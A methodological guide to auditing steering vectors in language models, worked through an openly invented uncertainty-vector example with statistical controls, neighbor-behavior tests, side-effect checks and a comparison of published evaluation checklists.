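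Balancing the data can't make the vector conditional, as the second clause requires. Suppose the trait side doubts weak evidence and trusts strong evidence, while the other side does the reverse. The difference in doubt is +1 for weak evidence and −1 for strong evidence, so with equal numbers of each, the differences average to zero and doubt drops out of the vector. Using only weak-evidence questions keeps the doubt but leaves out the condition, so an auditor who does this should expect the second clause to fail.

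### Step 3: rebuild the vector from independent prompts

Two more people now write their own contrasting prompts from the clauses, without seeing the first set. Their prompts can expose accidental choices in the first set. In one of Venkatesh and Kurapath's formality pairs, the formal prompt asks for a professional email about the quarter and the informal one asks for a text to a friend. The medium and audience change along with the formality, and another writer would probably have chosen a different setting.

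Suppose the three vectors have length one and every two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.70. If they share only one common component, each has a cosine of √0.7 = 0.84 with it. The average of the three comes closer:

√0.7 / √(0.7 + 0.3/3) = 0.94

Averaging weakens the confounds specific to one writer, but not a confound that all three writers introduced.

The auditor should also compare the vectors' effects on individual prompts. In Braun's comparison of prompt phrasings, average effects on each dataset often correlated above 0.8, but effects on individual examples correlated much less, and sometimes negatively. All three vectors should come from the same layer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 between vectors for the same cue built from different questions, except for a vector from layer 3, which aligned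 with none of the others. One of the aligned vectors came from pooled data, which may have inflated the cosines.

### Step 4: steer with control directions at matched doses

A random direction of the same length as the trait vector may disturb the model much less, which makes it too easy a baseline to beat. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead matches directions by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. It measures the change with KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows roughly with the square of the dose.

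Suppose the uncertainty vector reaches a KL divergence of 0.10 at a dose of 3, while a random direction needs a dose of 6 to reach the same divergence. At a dose of 3, the random direction would reach only 0.10 × (3/6)² = 0.025, a quarter of the uncertainty vector's divergence.

Even random directions can have sizable effects. In Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues found that 320 matched random directions produced an average of 26.5% of their anti-sycophancy vector's effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the doses. The auditor therefore needs several. If B is the number of random directions and k of them do at least as well as the vector, the p-value is

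p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

so a vector has to beat all 19 of 19 random directions to reach p = 0.05. The threshold of 3.5 control SDs in the risk study needed only eight, but it assumes that random effects follow a normal distribution.

Another possible control is to swap the two sides of randomly chosen pairs and rebuild the vector. Luo and colleagues found that such vectors often still contain much of the original. About a quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with the original vector, and the four that outperformed it had cosines of at least 0.80. If a trait vector doesn't outperform this control, the control may be nearly the same vector, so a report should include the cosines.

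#### How many prompts?

For each of 100 weak-evidence prompts, we subtract the unsteered score for admitting uncertainty from the steered one. Suppose the average difference is 30 points out of 100 and the differences have a standard deviation of 20. The 95% interval is

30 ± 1.96 × 20/√100 = 30 ± 3.9

or about ±4 points. Halving it would take 400 prompts. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of (1.96 + 0.84) × 2 = 5.6 points, so it could easily miss smaller ones. The best of the 19 random directions raises the score by 9 points, so general disturbance doesn't explain the effect.

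Sampling several answers per prompt also helps. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) describes a model steered toward short-term thinking that still chose to wait a year for a better car. At the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so another sample could have made the opposite choice.

### Step 5: test cases where the trait and its neighbors come apart

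Each test in the table uses 100 prompts on which the trait and one of its neighbors would produce different answers:

| Test | Trait | Neighbor | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, strong documents | Plain answer | Low confidence: added doubt | Doubt rises 18 ± 4 points |
| Strong documents, correcting a manager | Plain correction | Politeness: softer correction | Doubt rises 19 ± 4, about the same |
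| Weak documents, user wants detail | Detailed answer with doubt | Brevity: short answer | Length barely changes |
| Weak documents that favor one answer | That answer with doubt | Refusal: no answer | 12 answers become refusals |

The vector looks like low confidence with some refusal, rather than politeness or brevity. Refusals also increased in Ji and colleagues' experiments, even though they adjusted their uncertainty vector for each question. In Mistral-7B, confident false answers fell from 46.9% to 29.1%, but refusals rose from 7.8% to 21.2%.

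A vector can be partly selective without containing the condition. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that as uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B were strengthened, answers about improbable events became steadily less certain, while the effect on answers about probable events was small and levelled off. A probable event isn't the same as a well-supported claim, though, so the audit still needs the strong documents.

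Tests for a neighboring behavior have to measure that behavior directly. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a check that a vector for analogies wasn't merely making text simpler. On creative writing prompts, the steered text became longer and contained more analogies. But longer text can still be simpler, and Ong and colleagues found that steering another model toward analogies raised its score for beginner-friendly simplicity by 0.89 points.

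#### Setting a limit for unwanted changes

A statistically insignificant rise in doubt doesn't prove that the translation preserved the second clause, because the test may have been too small. The auditor should choose the largest acceptable rise, say 5 points, and require that no part of the confidence interval exceed it. With an interval of ±4 points, a measured rise of up to 1 point passes, a larger rise of up to 9 is inconclusive, and anything above 9 fails, including the invented rise of 18.

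Luo and colleagues used a similar limit to test whether an anti-sycophancy vector corrected facts or merely opposed the user. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored two models in two ways. All four scores improved when the user was wrong, but three fell when the user was right, which looks like general opposition.

Human ratings of free text changed the conclusion for one model. Both of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's scores had suggested opposition, but the share of its written answers with the correct fact rose by 17 points when the user was wrong and didn't fall when the user was right. The automatic judge couldn't replace the human raters because it scored only 0.56 against them on a measure of accuracy, below the study's threshold of 0.80. People should therefore rate at least some of the answers in these tests.

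### Step 6: measure side effects and compare with a prompt

If an auditor tests the 67 behaviors from the cross-effect matrix at the 5% level and none of them has really changed, the expected number of false alarms is

67 × 0.05 = 3.35

so about three apparent side effects would mean very little. Ong and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank/67, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. A single side effect would need a p-value of about 0.0007 to count on its own.

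The comparison prompt could be "If the document doesn't settle the question, say so and give the best-supported answer. Otherwise, answer plainly." It should be a serious attempt to produce the specified behavior, because in Yang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, a fixed instruction to express the concept reduced relevance nearly three times as much as prompts tailored to each concept and expressed the concept less strongly. The auditor then adjusts the vector's strength until steering matches the prompt on the weak-evidence clause.

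### Report each clause separately

The invented results can now go into one table:

| Outcome for the vector | Content | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause kept | Admits doubt when evidence is weak | +30 ± 4 | +30 ± 4 |
| Clause lost | Adds no doubt when evidence is strong | Doubt +18 ± 4 | Doubt +1 ± 4 |
| Clause partly lost | Gives the best-supported answer | 12 more refusals per 100 | 1 more |
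| Content added | Less thorough answers | −8 ± 4 | −1 ± 4 |

A single score for expressed uncertainty, averaged over equal numbers of weak and strong documents, would have been +24 for steering and about +16 for the prompt. The vector would have looked better because it raises expressed uncertainty whether or not the condition is met.

### Decide what to do with the vector

The table leads to different decisions depending on where the problem lies:

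| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A neighbor predicts the results in step 5 better than the trait does | Rename the vector |
| Surface features predict the labels, or independently built vectors act differently on the same prompts | Rebuild the data and repeat the tests |
| A clause fails only in situations that software can recognize | Restrict use to other situations, then test the restriction |
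| A prompt produces the trait as strongly with fewer losses or side effects | Use the prompt |
| Prompting also fails, or users can easily override it | Train the model, then audit the trained model |
| An interval includes the limit | Test more prompts before deciding |

In the example, doubt rises 60% as much with strong evidence as with weak evidence, so "expresses doubt" is a more accurate name. An engineer could restrict the vector to questions for which a search found only weak sources, but that wouldn't prevent the refusals. The prompt has neither problem, so it is the better choice.

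A vector that doesn't beat its controls might still contain the trait, because the test may be too weak to detect it. Luo and colleagues recommend adding artificial directions whose alignment with the behavior is known, to find out how strong an alignment must be for the test to detect it.

### Access to weights and limited budgets

Splitting the description and checking the examples require only text. Building vectors and running control directions require access to the model's weights, or a service that lets the auditor read and edit activations. The tests in steps 5 and 6 need only the model's answers, so an outside auditor can run them if the developer provides a way to turn the vector on and off. Yuan and Vlachos point out that Cross-Rule Transfer also works this way.

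The full side-effect measurement takes the most compute. For each model, Ong and colleagues used roughly 30 to 35 GPU-hours on each of six sets of prompts. A smaller audit could use 100 weak-evidence and 100 strong-evidence prompts, each answered once without steering, once with steering and once with the comparison prompt, for a total of 600 answers. Running 19 random directions on 25 of the weak-evidence prompts adds 475 answers.

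With so little data, the auditor should keep the clause list, the surface-feature check and the strong-evidence test, because without them a vector can wrongly appear successful. The auditor can limit the rebuild to one independent vector and the side-effect check to about ten behaviors chosen in advance, such as refusal, thoroughness and factual accuracy.

### How published checklists compare

There is no agreed reporting standard for steering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists shared evaluation standards among the field's priorities and also calls for guidance on when steering works better than the alternatives. Several narrower proposals overlap with this audit:

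| Proposal | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pres and colleagues | Open-ended tests, token probabilities, comparable scores across behaviors, an unsteered baseline | Checks of the training examples, near neighbors |
| Yuan and Vlachos | Cross-Rule Transfer, results with and without a gate, counts of each answer label, comparison with simply boosting a label, overlap with label directions | Independent rebuilds, comparison with a prompt |
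| Luo and colleagues | Matched doses, several kinds of control, separate claims about each effect, a check of the test's sensitivity | Named side effects, comparison with a prompt |
| Yang and colleagues | 15 measures covering the concept, side effects, other languages and dependence on training data | Near neighbors of each concept |

Yang and colleagues measure dependence on training data by drawing different samples of the same size, but this can't reveal a confound present in all the examples. Luo and colleagues' protocol has the strictest controls, and it requires different checks for claiming that a vector works than for claiming that it doesn't. None of the four proposals includes a step for breaking the written description into clauses, so a vector for general doubt could be labeled "admits uncertainty when evidence is weak" and still do well on most of them.
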